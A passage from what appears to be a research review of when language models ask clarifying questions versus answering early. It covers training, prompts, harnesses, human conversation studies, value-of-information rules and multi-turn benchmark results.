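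where n is the number of missing details that the answer revealed, n_max is a cap, and α sets how much each detail counts. Q estimates how complete the final answer would be if the conversation continued from there, minus a penalty for each extra turn. A question that reveals nothing gets a lower reward because it wastes a turn. The model being trained never sees the missing details. It learns to favour the questions that earned more than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation.

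After this training, Qwen3.5-27B responded with questions to 88.4% of intent-vague requests and 91.2% of fully vague ones, up from 1.6% and 2.0%. Its scores on six tests of coding, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge stayed the same or improved slightly, so its rate of asking rose more than fortyfold while its knowledge barely changed. Zhang and colleagues say that developers can control how often the model asks by adjusting the reward settings, and should choose settings that suit the application.

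### System prompts and harnesses

Changing a model's instructions takes much less work than training it. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions, it did so for 38.4% of intent-vague requests and 47.2% of fully vague ones. They take this as confirmation that the model already had the ability to ask and that its training had suppressed that ability.

That seems only half right to me. The same prompt made the model ask about 42.8% of the complete requests, which is more often than it asked about the intent-vague ones. The prompt showed that Qwen could produce questions. It gave little sign that Qwen could tell when a question was needed. (Whether models register doubts that they don't voice is better tested by looking at their internal activity.)

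Shaikh and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5 in 2023. They told it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge as a trained therapist would, without overdoing it. Follow-up questions nearly quadrupled to 42.3% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for humans, but it still agreed with people about when to ask them less than two people agreed with each other. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2% of messages, and their placement matched that of human clarifications no better than chance.

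Instructions can also rule out questions without mentioning them. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave models planning problems in which the user had left out some goals, and told them to name all the goals. None of the models asked a question. Because the prompt requested an answer, the lack of questions is weak evidence about whether the models detected that goals were missing.

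OpenClaw, one of the MultiVerse harnesses, instructs the model to be resourceful and "come back with answers, not questions", but also to ask before taking external actions when in doubt. On one task, GPT 5.6 Sol running in OpenClaw made more than 150 tool calls to search the apps for information only the user had. In the bare harness, a simple loop with no such instructions, it asked the user and got the answer.

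Switching harness can make a model ask less often, even when the new harness's instructions seem to favour asking. OpenHands includes instructions to confirm certain plans and risky changes with the user. When Yang and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.6 from the bare harness to OpenHands, the share of attempts without a user reply rose from 30.3% to 42.7%. The cause is hard to identify, because the harnesses also differ in how they present tools and manage long conversations. The instruction to ask for missing information also moved from the system prompt in the bare harness to the first user message, below the harness's own prompt, in the others.

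### Developers' rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

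This makes asking depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do, as well as on uncertainty. A model that follows the rule might ask about a small doubt before deleting files but go ahead despite a larger doubt when drafting a birthday poem. Its questions would therefore be a poor measure of its uncertainty.

The rule is also easy to override. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier version of the Model Spec. OpenAI says that most of the document is guidelines that users and developers can override. A company running a chatbot for tenants could therefore tell it never to ask questions, and the chatbot could obey without breaking OpenAI's rules. Similarly, the instructions for MultiVerse's single-turn tasks require agents to act on their own and never ask for clarification.

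The guideline offers stating assumptions as another way to handle doubt. "I've assumed you want a repair, so tell me if you'd prefer a new boiler" lets the tenant correct a misunderstanding without first answering a question. A simple count would record this statement as an assertion. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts without a user reply, they found that four of the agents had invited the user to correct or extend the finished work, and they did not count these invitations as consulting the user.

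### Comparing models by how often they ask

Because prompts and training can change the rate so much, a model that asks more questions than another isn't necessarily more careful or less sure of what the user wants. The useful comparison is how often a model asks when information is missing versus when it isn't.

This comparison uses Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that a request was complete if the model answered it without asking. The calculation assumes that half of all requests are complete and half are fully vague.

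| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when fully vague | Asks when complete | Chance that the request was complete if the model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 2.0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 52% |
| Uncertainty estimate decides when to ask | 62.4% | 56.4% | 54% |
| Trained to imitate the best dialogues | 85.6% | 6.4% | 87% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 92% |

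When the released version answers without asking, we learn almost nothing about whether it had the information it needed. After DialogGRPO, answering without asking is good evidence that it did. We can't see this difference in the overall rate of asking, because on the same half-and-half mix of requests, the prompted version would ask a question about 45% of the time and the DialogGRPO version about 48%.

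A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same instructions, harness and requests, including some requests that are already complete. Even then, the result may not carry over to other kinds of request. AmbigQA is a set of factual questions, many of which have more than one valid reading. The DialogGRPO version of Qwen asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, while Gemma3-27B, trained in the same way, did so on 34.4%. Before the training, both models did so on 1.1%.

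## Should questions become rarer as a conversation goes on?

Questions about any one matter should become rarer as the speakers settle it, because each answer leaves less to ask about. People do ask fewer questions in experiments where they keep returning to the same subject. But a speaker may also stop asking after becoming sure of something false, or because asking seems too much trouble, and a count of questions can't distinguish these cases from a settled matter.

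### People stop checking what they have settled

The classic evidence comes from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the cards in a particular order. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

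In the first round, one director said a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth, the director just called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in round one and 8 in round six. Both partners also checked on a much smaller percentage of card placements.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
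| Matcher sought more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Matcher sought confirmation | 37% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Director followed up after the matcher had accepted | 35% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 5% |

Some of the matchers' requests for more description were only a hesitant "um" or a silence, so the table covers more than questions. Still, the checking nearly vanished, and the error rate was only 2%, so the students had understood each other. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise their total joint work. Finding a description that both accept takes effort the first time, but after that a short name is enough.

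The directors' follow-ups fell to a seventh of their initial number, but their word count also fell to a fifth, so the rate of follow-ups per word fell by only about a quarter. A model that stops asking questions but keeps giving long replies is therefore not behaving like these student directors.

Researchers disagree about what the drop in word count measures. Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard (2023), in *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, reviewed 23 articles that used similar matching tasks. They note that the drop could indicate common ground, less joint effort, or speakers tailoring their words to the listener. They recommend also measuring content, such as whether a speaker says "the ice skater" or "an ice skater". Using "the" signals that the speaker expects the partner to know which figure it is.

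### New subjects bring new questions

The students kept returning to the same 12 figures, but most conversations move on to new subjects. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages. Although these people had plenty of common ground, listeners signalled trouble with what somebody had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

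Together, the two studies suggest that questions should become rarer as a conversation stays on one subject and return when something new comes up. For instance, a model that has settled everything about the boiler has a new reason to ask questions when the tenant's sister moves in.

People also tend to ask immediately. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (2001), searched about 150,000 words of recorded British conversation for clarification requests. These made up just under 3% of sentences overall and just under 4% in everyday talk. Of the requests, 78% concerned the previous sentence, and over 96% concerned one of the previous four. The few sentences after new information are therefore the best place to look for a missing question.

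The human rates are only a rough guide to how often a chatbot should ask questions. About 35% of the clarification requests that Purver and colleagues found were about which words the speaker had used, as when someone says "Eh?" after mishearing, and there is much less need for those in typed conversation.

### When a question is worth its cost

In decision theory, a question is worth asking when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the time and annoyance of asking. Suppose "sort out the boiler" could mean a repair or a replacement. A letter that gets this right is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question that settles the matter subtracts 0.2 for time and annoyance. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, however unsure the model is beforehand.

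If the model thinks each reading is 50% likely, answering immediately is worth 0.5, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure of one reading, answering is worth 0.9, so it should go ahead. In general, if p is the probability of the likelier reading, s is the value of getting the answer right and c is the cost of the question, the model should ask when

s × (1 − p) > c

With s = 1 and c = 0.2, asking is worthwhile until the model is 80% sure. If a mistake were ten times as bad, asking would be worthwhile until the model was 98% sure. The question also has to be likely to help. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the tenant can settle the matter. A question asked at 50% certainty then gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is less than c, so a speaker can be as unsure as possible and still be right not to ask.

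Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies this kind of rule to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar if it was high. The two cut-offs depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Users could also set the cut-offs themselves, so two copies of LookOut could estimate the same probability for an email and still differ in whether they asked.

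Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extended the approach to language models with many possible questions. The value of a question is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b after y) − V(b)

Here b is the model's current set of probabilities, V(b) is the expected value of its best action given those probabilities, and the sum runs over every possible reply y. The model selects the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts if no question is worth asking. In the boiler example at 50% certainty, each of the two replies leads to an answer worth 1, so the question is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before the penalty.

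They tested the method on a game of twenty questions that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a patient, worth 10. For each penalty per question, they compared the method with the best of several simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a set level of confidence. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler policy |
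|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The comparison favours the simpler policies, because the researchers chose the best one for each cost after seeing the results. Even so, the last row shows a weakness in the method. Never asking would have scored 0, so the model must have asked questions that gained less than they cost. With accurate probabilities, that shouldn't happen on average. The cause is probably the model's own estimates, which Dong and colleagues found to be less well calibrated for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

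They also penalized every question equally. Real users probably mind the fifth question more than the first, which would make questions rarer over a conversation even if the model learned nothing.

### A question can come too late

When an agent works through a long task, an answer also loses value as the work goes on. If it has already built most of a report around calendar quarters, learning that the user meant fiscal quarters saves only the remaining work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

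value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If a question was worth 0.5 at the start and 70% of the actions so far depend on the answer, the question is now worth at most 0.15. That is less than a penalty of 0.2 for asking, so the agent should stop asking even if it is as unsure as before.

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect in more than 6,000 runs. They gave agents incomplete instructions for 84 task variants and supplied the missing information partway through. The agents couldn't ask for it. The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that require software tools. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

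| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Information about the data source helped less, and its benefit faded more gradually.

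Gulati and colleagues also report that supplying information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it, which is too strong as a general claim. It fits the 0.25 in the last column, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it arrived 90% of the way through. The samples are also small, with 18 combinations of model and task in the goal column and 28 in the other.

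In a separate experiment, three models decided for themselves when to ask. Each completed 100 sessions of simulated office work from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions and succeeded in 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, long after information about the goal had lost most of its value on MCP-Atlas.

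So the model that asked more often had the lower success rate. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways. Their description of the questions counts against it, since they found GPT-5.2's specific and Claude's broader. Questions also had little room to help on this benchmark, where supplying a missing goal from the start raised success only from 0.12 to 0.20 in the main experiment. The difference between 3% and 11% probably reflects how well each model does office work more than how it asks questions.

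### Three speakers who stop asking

Three hypothetical housing advisers are each talking with a different tenant who wants a letter to "sort out" the boiler. Each adviser asks whether the tenant wants a repair or a replacement, and each tenant wants a repair. Later, each tenant wants another letter to "sort out" the cooker. As before, a correct letter is worth 1 to the tenant, and each question takes away 0.2.

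Ana's tenant has mentioned preferring to have things repaired. Ana is 90% sure that this includes the cooker, and in cases like this she is right 90% of the time. Ben's tenant hasn't mentioned any such preference. Ben is also 90% sure, but only because he assumes that his tenant's choice about the boiler applies to the cooker too, and he is right half the time. Chloe knows that she doesn't know what her tenant would prefer, but her tenant seemed irritated by the question about the boiler, so she now assigns a penalty of 0.6 to asking a question.

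| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the likelier reading | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of being right | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Value of answering, as the adviser sees it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value of asking, as the adviser sees it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Actual value of answering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three write the letter without asking. If each has made nine assertions since the question about the boiler, each has a question share of 0.1 for the whole conversation and 0 since that question. But only Ana has learned what her tenant wants. Asking would have been worth 0.8 to Ben and Chloe, so each of them loses 0.3 by guessing. (If Chloe has read her tenant correctly and the question really would cost 0.6, she is right to guess.)

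Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who lets the conversation continue may wrongly believe they have understood, as Ben does, or may only be pretending. Chloe also continues without believing that she has understood. Asking the advisers how sure they are would reveal Chloe's problem but not Ben's. To find Ben's mistake, someone has to check his letters against what his tenants wanted.

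Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, ran this kind of check on language models. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decision-making with incomplete information.) In their shopping test, a simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and the model decides when it has enough information to choose a product. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the researchers had the model rank 15 candidates and, for some models, rate its confidence in each. They could then group outcomes by whether the model was right and whether it was confident when it stopped.

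They also trained one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a reward for ranking the right product highly and a small charge for each turn.

| When the model stopped, it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 11.0% | 16.9% |
| Unsure but right | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Confident and wrong | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| Unsure and wrong | 32.0% | 57.5% |

The trained model stopped after 7.9 turns on average, compared with 8.9 before training. It was right more often and much less often confidently wrong, although the number of turns alone would make it look slightly hastier. It resembled Ben less and Chloe more, since it now stopped while unsure in most conversations. The penalty for each turn may have led to this, although "unsure" here only means less confident than in the median conversation.

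A model may also stop asking questions for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned in the conversation. Across shopping, office work and coding, GPT-5.4 committed to a task after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, while the untrained Qwen3.5-9B took 6.4 to 8.5. Dai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by how soon they committed barely changed between settings, which looks more like a general tendency of each model than a response to each user.

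The number of turns also doesn't show how useful the questions were. In a small study with five products, people playing the assistant identified the right one 48% of the time, and the best model did so 36.9% of the time. When the researchers gave the models transcripts of those people's conversations, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so the models could work out what the user wanted more often when a person had asked the questions.

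### How much a decline can tell us

The diagnostic value of a decline in questions depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how common the decline is in failing conversations divided by how common it is in healthy ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, a model has lost track of the user in 20% of conversations, and questions decline in 90% of those and 80% of the rest. These figures fit the expectation that most healthy conversations show a decline.

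Out of 100 conversations, 20 are failing and 18 of those show a decline. Of the 80 healthy ones, 64 do. A decline therefore identifies 82 conversations, of which 18 are failing, or 22%. Before counting any questions, we would have said 20%. The same calculation in odds is

0.25 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 0.28

and odds of 0.28 to 1 are a probability of 22%.

Better counting wouldn't help much, because healthy conversations usually show a decline too. Even if every failing conversation showed one, the ratio would be only 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability of failure would rise to 24%. The absence of a decline is more informative. It occurs in 2 of the failing conversations and 16 of the healthy ones, so the probability of failure falls to 11%.

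A decline in questions is more useful evidence if we also know what information is still missing. Suppose we look only at moments when the model lacks something it needs, such as just after the tenant mentions the sister. A failing model might ask nothing at 90% of these moments and a healthy one at 30%, because a healthy model will sometimes judge that a guess is good enough. The likelihood ratio is now 3, which raises a 20% probability of failure to 43%. When nothing is missing, healthy and failing models both have little reason to ask, so the ratio is close to 1 and including those moments dilutes the evidence.

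The 20% starting point may be too low for these moments, because conversations with unfilled gaps are probably more likely to be failing already. The conversations also need to have similar stakes and a similar burden of asking, because both affect whether a guess is sensible.

If we knew what information each person was missing, we could tell Ana, whose tenant had already told her enough, from Ben and Chloe. Ben and Chloe lack the same information and neither asks for it, so to tell them apart we would also need to know how confident each of them is.

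## Do conversations go wrong when a model answers before it asks?

Conversations fail more often when a model commits to an answer early, but the early answer seems to be only part of the cause. Researchers have found that deleting a model's earlier replies usually improves its final answer, while telling it to wait often makes it less accurate.

Much of the evidence comes from one test and later tests based on it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took instructions that models could usually follow when given all at once, and revealed them piece by piece.

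### One problem in five pieces

In one of the problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. That means 8 melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four each give a fact: the fight is with his sister, he can make 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given every shard except the one about melting could reasonably answer "three hours".

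A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It opened with the first piece and then revealed at most one more per turn, in its own words and in whatever order suited the conversation. The model under test was not told that the request would arrive in pieces. After each turn, software sorted the model's reply into one of seven types. The examples below are invented, and the last column shows how each reply would count towards the question share.

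| Response type | Example | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | "He'll be ready in three hours." | a |
| Clarification | "How many snowballs does he need?" | q |
| Interrogation | "How many does he need, and how fast can he make them?" | q |
| Discussion | "We can divide the number he needs by his hourly rate." | a |
| Hedging | "If he needs 40, two hours. If he needs 60, three." | a |
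| Refusal | "I don't have enough information to answer." | a |
| Missing | (an empty reply) | Neither |

"Hedging" here means offering several conditional answers, not softening a claim with "probably". The refusal is also a problem for counting questions, because the model openly admits ignorance but its share of questions still falls.

The test scored only answer attempts. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or when the simulated user had nothing left to reveal. The user kept supplying information whether or not the model asked, so a question could affect which piece came next but gained the model little else. The test is therefore much better at showing the harm of answering early than the benefit of asking.

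### What happened to the 15 models

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used 600 instructions from six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Ten runs per instruction in each condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

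Laban and colleagues found that every model did worse on every task when the instructions arrived in pieces. They describe the drop both as a fall from about 90% to 65% and as an average loss of 39% of the original score. Averaging the losses they publish for each model reproduces the 39%. The 90% can't be an average over all six tasks, since even the best model averaged only 78% with complete instructions.

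The rewording explains little of the loss, because models that received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The number of pieces didn't matter much either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse when an instruction came in two pieces. But the same two models lost almost nothing when each turn gave them two more sentences to translate. They could leave their earlier translation unchanged when a new sentence arrived, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

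Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical instruction, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points.

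These figures make the models' abilities look more intact than they were. Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in ten runs out of ten when it gets all the information at once, but in only two out of ten when the information comes in pieces. The usual percentile calculation gives an aptitude of 100 in both cases and counts the whole decline as unreliability. The split shows that models could often still reach the right answer in some runs, but not that they nearly always could.

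Reducing the randomness in the models' replies didn't make them reliable when instructions came in pieces. With GPT-4o's randomness setting at zero, unreliability was 2.8 points for complete instructions. When the instructions came in pieces, it was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's setting also at zero.

### Early answers, longer answers and forgotten turns

To find out what went wrong, Laban and colleagues grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted an answer.

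| First answer attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first 20% of turns | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| In the last 20% | 64.4 |

These averages cover only code and arithmetic. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, which left almost nothing to compare. Laban and colleagues say that waiting longer went with higher scores for every model, but for four of the 15, scores fell at some point as the wait grew longer. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 66.4 when it first answered 60–80% of the way through the conversation and 50.2 when it waited until the last fifth.

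A model that spent three turns discussing the problem counts as having waited, just like one that spent them asking questions, so this also doesn't compare answering with asking.

Laban and colleagues suspect that a model that answers early guesses at the missing details, then later treats those guesses as part of the request. Answers grew longer over a conversation, which fits this explanation. When the request came in pieces, final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received everything at once, which suggests that code written for abandoned guesses stayed in. If so, leftover guesses would make a model's answers both worse and longer, and the extra length would lower its question share.

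Models also made less use of information from the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents on each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% were to documents from the second or third. A model that makes little use of the middle turns could miss the information that should have led it to abandon its early guess.

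Longer replies also tended to come with lower scores. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction. On code, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3, while those with the longest scored 42.5. The exception was tasks that required calling software tools, where the runs with the shortest replies scored worst. Holding the model and instruction fixed makes this a fairer comparison than the one based on when the model first answered, though the models still determined how long their replies were.

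### Why the timing of answers doesn't settle the cause

A model that waits has the obvious advantage of knowing more when it answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, notes that in a text conversation, "a later answer is simply a better informed one." This explains why early answers are usually wrong. It doesn't fully explain the scores above, because models that answered early still received the remaining pieces and had more attempts, yet did worse.

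A bigger problem is that each conversation ended once the model answered correctly. If Laban and colleagues measured progress through a conversation against the turns that actually took place, as their description suggests, a correct first answer nearly always counts as late.

Suppose a model always gives its first answer on turn 3 of a five-turn problem, and a wrong first answer does no lasting harm. In 100 conversations, 20 first answers are right, and those conversations end on turn 3. The other 80 continue to turn 5, and the model solves 48 of them, or 60%. Relative to conversation length, the first answer came at the very end of the 20 solved on turn 3 and 60% of the way through the other 80. Later first answers therefore appear far more successful, although every first answer came on the same turn.

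The models also chose when to answer. Some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to solve, in which case the early answer would be a symptom of the difficulty. *Composition, Not Conversation* suggests forcing models to commit to an answer at a fixed turn, which would remove this confound.

### Deleting replies and making models wait

In one experiment, Laban and colleagues got closer to the cause by having the simulated user restate everything in a single message at the end of a piecemeal conversation, then giving the model a final attempt.

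| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, then everything restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

On that last attempt, the model had the complete request, just as in the one-message condition. The remaining difference of 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini must come from the earlier conversation. But that conversation included the user's scattered messages as well as the model's replies.

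Later experiments separated the two by deleting only the replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on 48 tasks each. GPT-4o-mini's final success rate was 68.8% with its earlier replies in the conversation and 89.6% without them. Mistral-7B's rose from 6.3% to 35.4% when its replies were removed. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) ran a similar test on six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies raised accuracy by between 2.4 and 12.1 points, and wrong replies made later answers more likely to repeat the same mistake.

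A model's earlier replies cause some of its later failures, but those replies aren't always premature answers. Mistral-7B typically failed by continuing to say that it needed more information, even on the last turn, when it had everything. Deleting its earlier replies stopped this.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that replays of this kind keep the user's messages fixed, so they can't show how a reply would change what the user says next. With real users, a wrong early answer might prompt a useful correction.

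If answering too early were the main reason conversations go wrong, making models wait should help. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested four ways of making them wait on the arithmetic problems. One was to tell the model not to answer until the user had stated every value it needed, and another was to require it to begin each reply by declaring whether it was ready. In the other two, a judge decided on each turn whether the model could answer. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the model itself in a separate step.

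| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Told to wait | 29.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Declares readiness | 27.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges | 28.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Model judges itself | 30.7 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 63.0 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 cases. The five improvements all came from the two largest models, so waiting may help a model that can judge when it has enough information to answer. A model that judges this poorly loses more by withholding answers than it gains by avoiding bad guesses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.4% when it acted as its own judge, probably because it almost never judged that it was ready to answer.

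Even without an intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations after receiving every piece of the problem. If it had answered those and been right as often as when it received the problem in one message (71.5%), it would have recovered about 16 of the 27 points it lost by receiving the problem in pieces. The unanswered conversations may have been harder than average, but much of the loss that seems to come from answering too soon could come from never answering.

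These interventions didn't make each model wait for exactly the right turn to answer, so they don't rule out a benefit from perfect timing. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (April 2026) still described it as unclear whether withholding answers improves performance.

### Is it reasonable to answer early?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defend early answers as a rational response to training. Developers train models to be helpful, and that training often penalises evasive replies. A model given an incomplete request therefore guesses what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer. This works well enough if the user objects to wrong guesses, and an early answer does little harm if the model later revises it.

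Laban and colleagues' simulated user never objected. If the model said that Jay needed three hours, the user supplied the next piece of information without replying "no, some of them melt". Liu and colleagues argue that models often treat such a message as confirmation of what they just said.

A person might make the same mistake, since Clark and Schaefer count moving on to the next relevant point as a sign of understanding. Real users complain more, though. In Shaikh and colleagues' chatbot logs, users frequently make corrections and rephrase what they said.

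Laban and colleagues reply, in effect, that their simulation is too easy rather than too hard, because the simulated user always supplies everything by the end. Both arguments seem sound. Real users make more corrections than the simulated one but also leave more out, and we can't tell from these experiments which difference matters more.

Liu and colleagues divide success into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

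P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

C is the conversation so far, R is the right response, and the sum covers every intention I the user might have. In the reported tests, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% with complete instructions (the four reported task scores average nearer 91%) and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. If the model could succeed only by identifying the right request, it identified that request in about 52% of cases (48.5/92.7).

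To improve that figure, they added a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request and passes it to the assistant. The mediator follows rules learned from a few pairs of failed conversations and successful requests. With it, GPT-5.2's average rose to 72.6%, GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. A summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%, and a memory system only to 56.5%, so simple forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem.

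Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that models fail by misreading users. But under one of their published rules, the mediator must use only details the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies. The rewritten request therefore leaves out the model's early guesses, so the improvement fits Laban and colleagues' explanation equally well.

They go too far in arguing that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap because the necessary information is missing. The information is missing in the early turns, but the user has supplied all of it by the last one. The mediator recovered 20 points or more by reorganising what was already in the conversation.

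### Training models to wait, and to use what they hear

Chen, Wu and Leskovec closed most of the gap through training, at least in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They began with example conversations in which the assistant waits to answer until it has everything it needs, and asks for specific missing details where it can. About 45% of its replies while waiting were questions and the rest were statements, so a model can learn to wait well even when fewer than half of its replies in the meantime are questions.

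In the next stage, the model worked on each problem both as a single list and as a conversation containing its own replies. Training moved the probabilities it gave each word of the final answer in the conversation closer to those it gave with the list. The earlier replies were part of the input, but this stage didn't train them directly.

| Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
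| One piece at a time, before training | 44.7% |
| After learning from the example conversations | 55.6% |
| After both stages | 71.7% |
| All the pieces in one message, before training | 71.5% |

The example conversations accounted for 11 of the 27 points gained. They also included correct final answers, so waiting to answer doesn't explain all 11. The other 16 points came from learning to answer properly at the end of a conversation. Across five models, the full method closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on arithmetic. It also cut the share of conversations that Llama-3.1-8B left unanswered from 22.2% to 3.3%.

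In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) studied the same two skills in questions about company finances. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations that included clarifying questions. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they asked 68% and 71% of the time. But when they correctly chose to ask, their final answers were right in only 28% and 18% of cases. Together, these rates imply that the models asked and then answered correctly on about 19% and 13% of ambiguous questions.

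Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is using the user's reply. That may be true, but their figures don't separate this from the difficulty of asking a good question. A model got credit for asking even if it asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated user then answered only "irrelevant", so some of the failures must come from bad questions. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone counting questions, because the count rose sharply while most of these exchanges still ended in a wrong answer.

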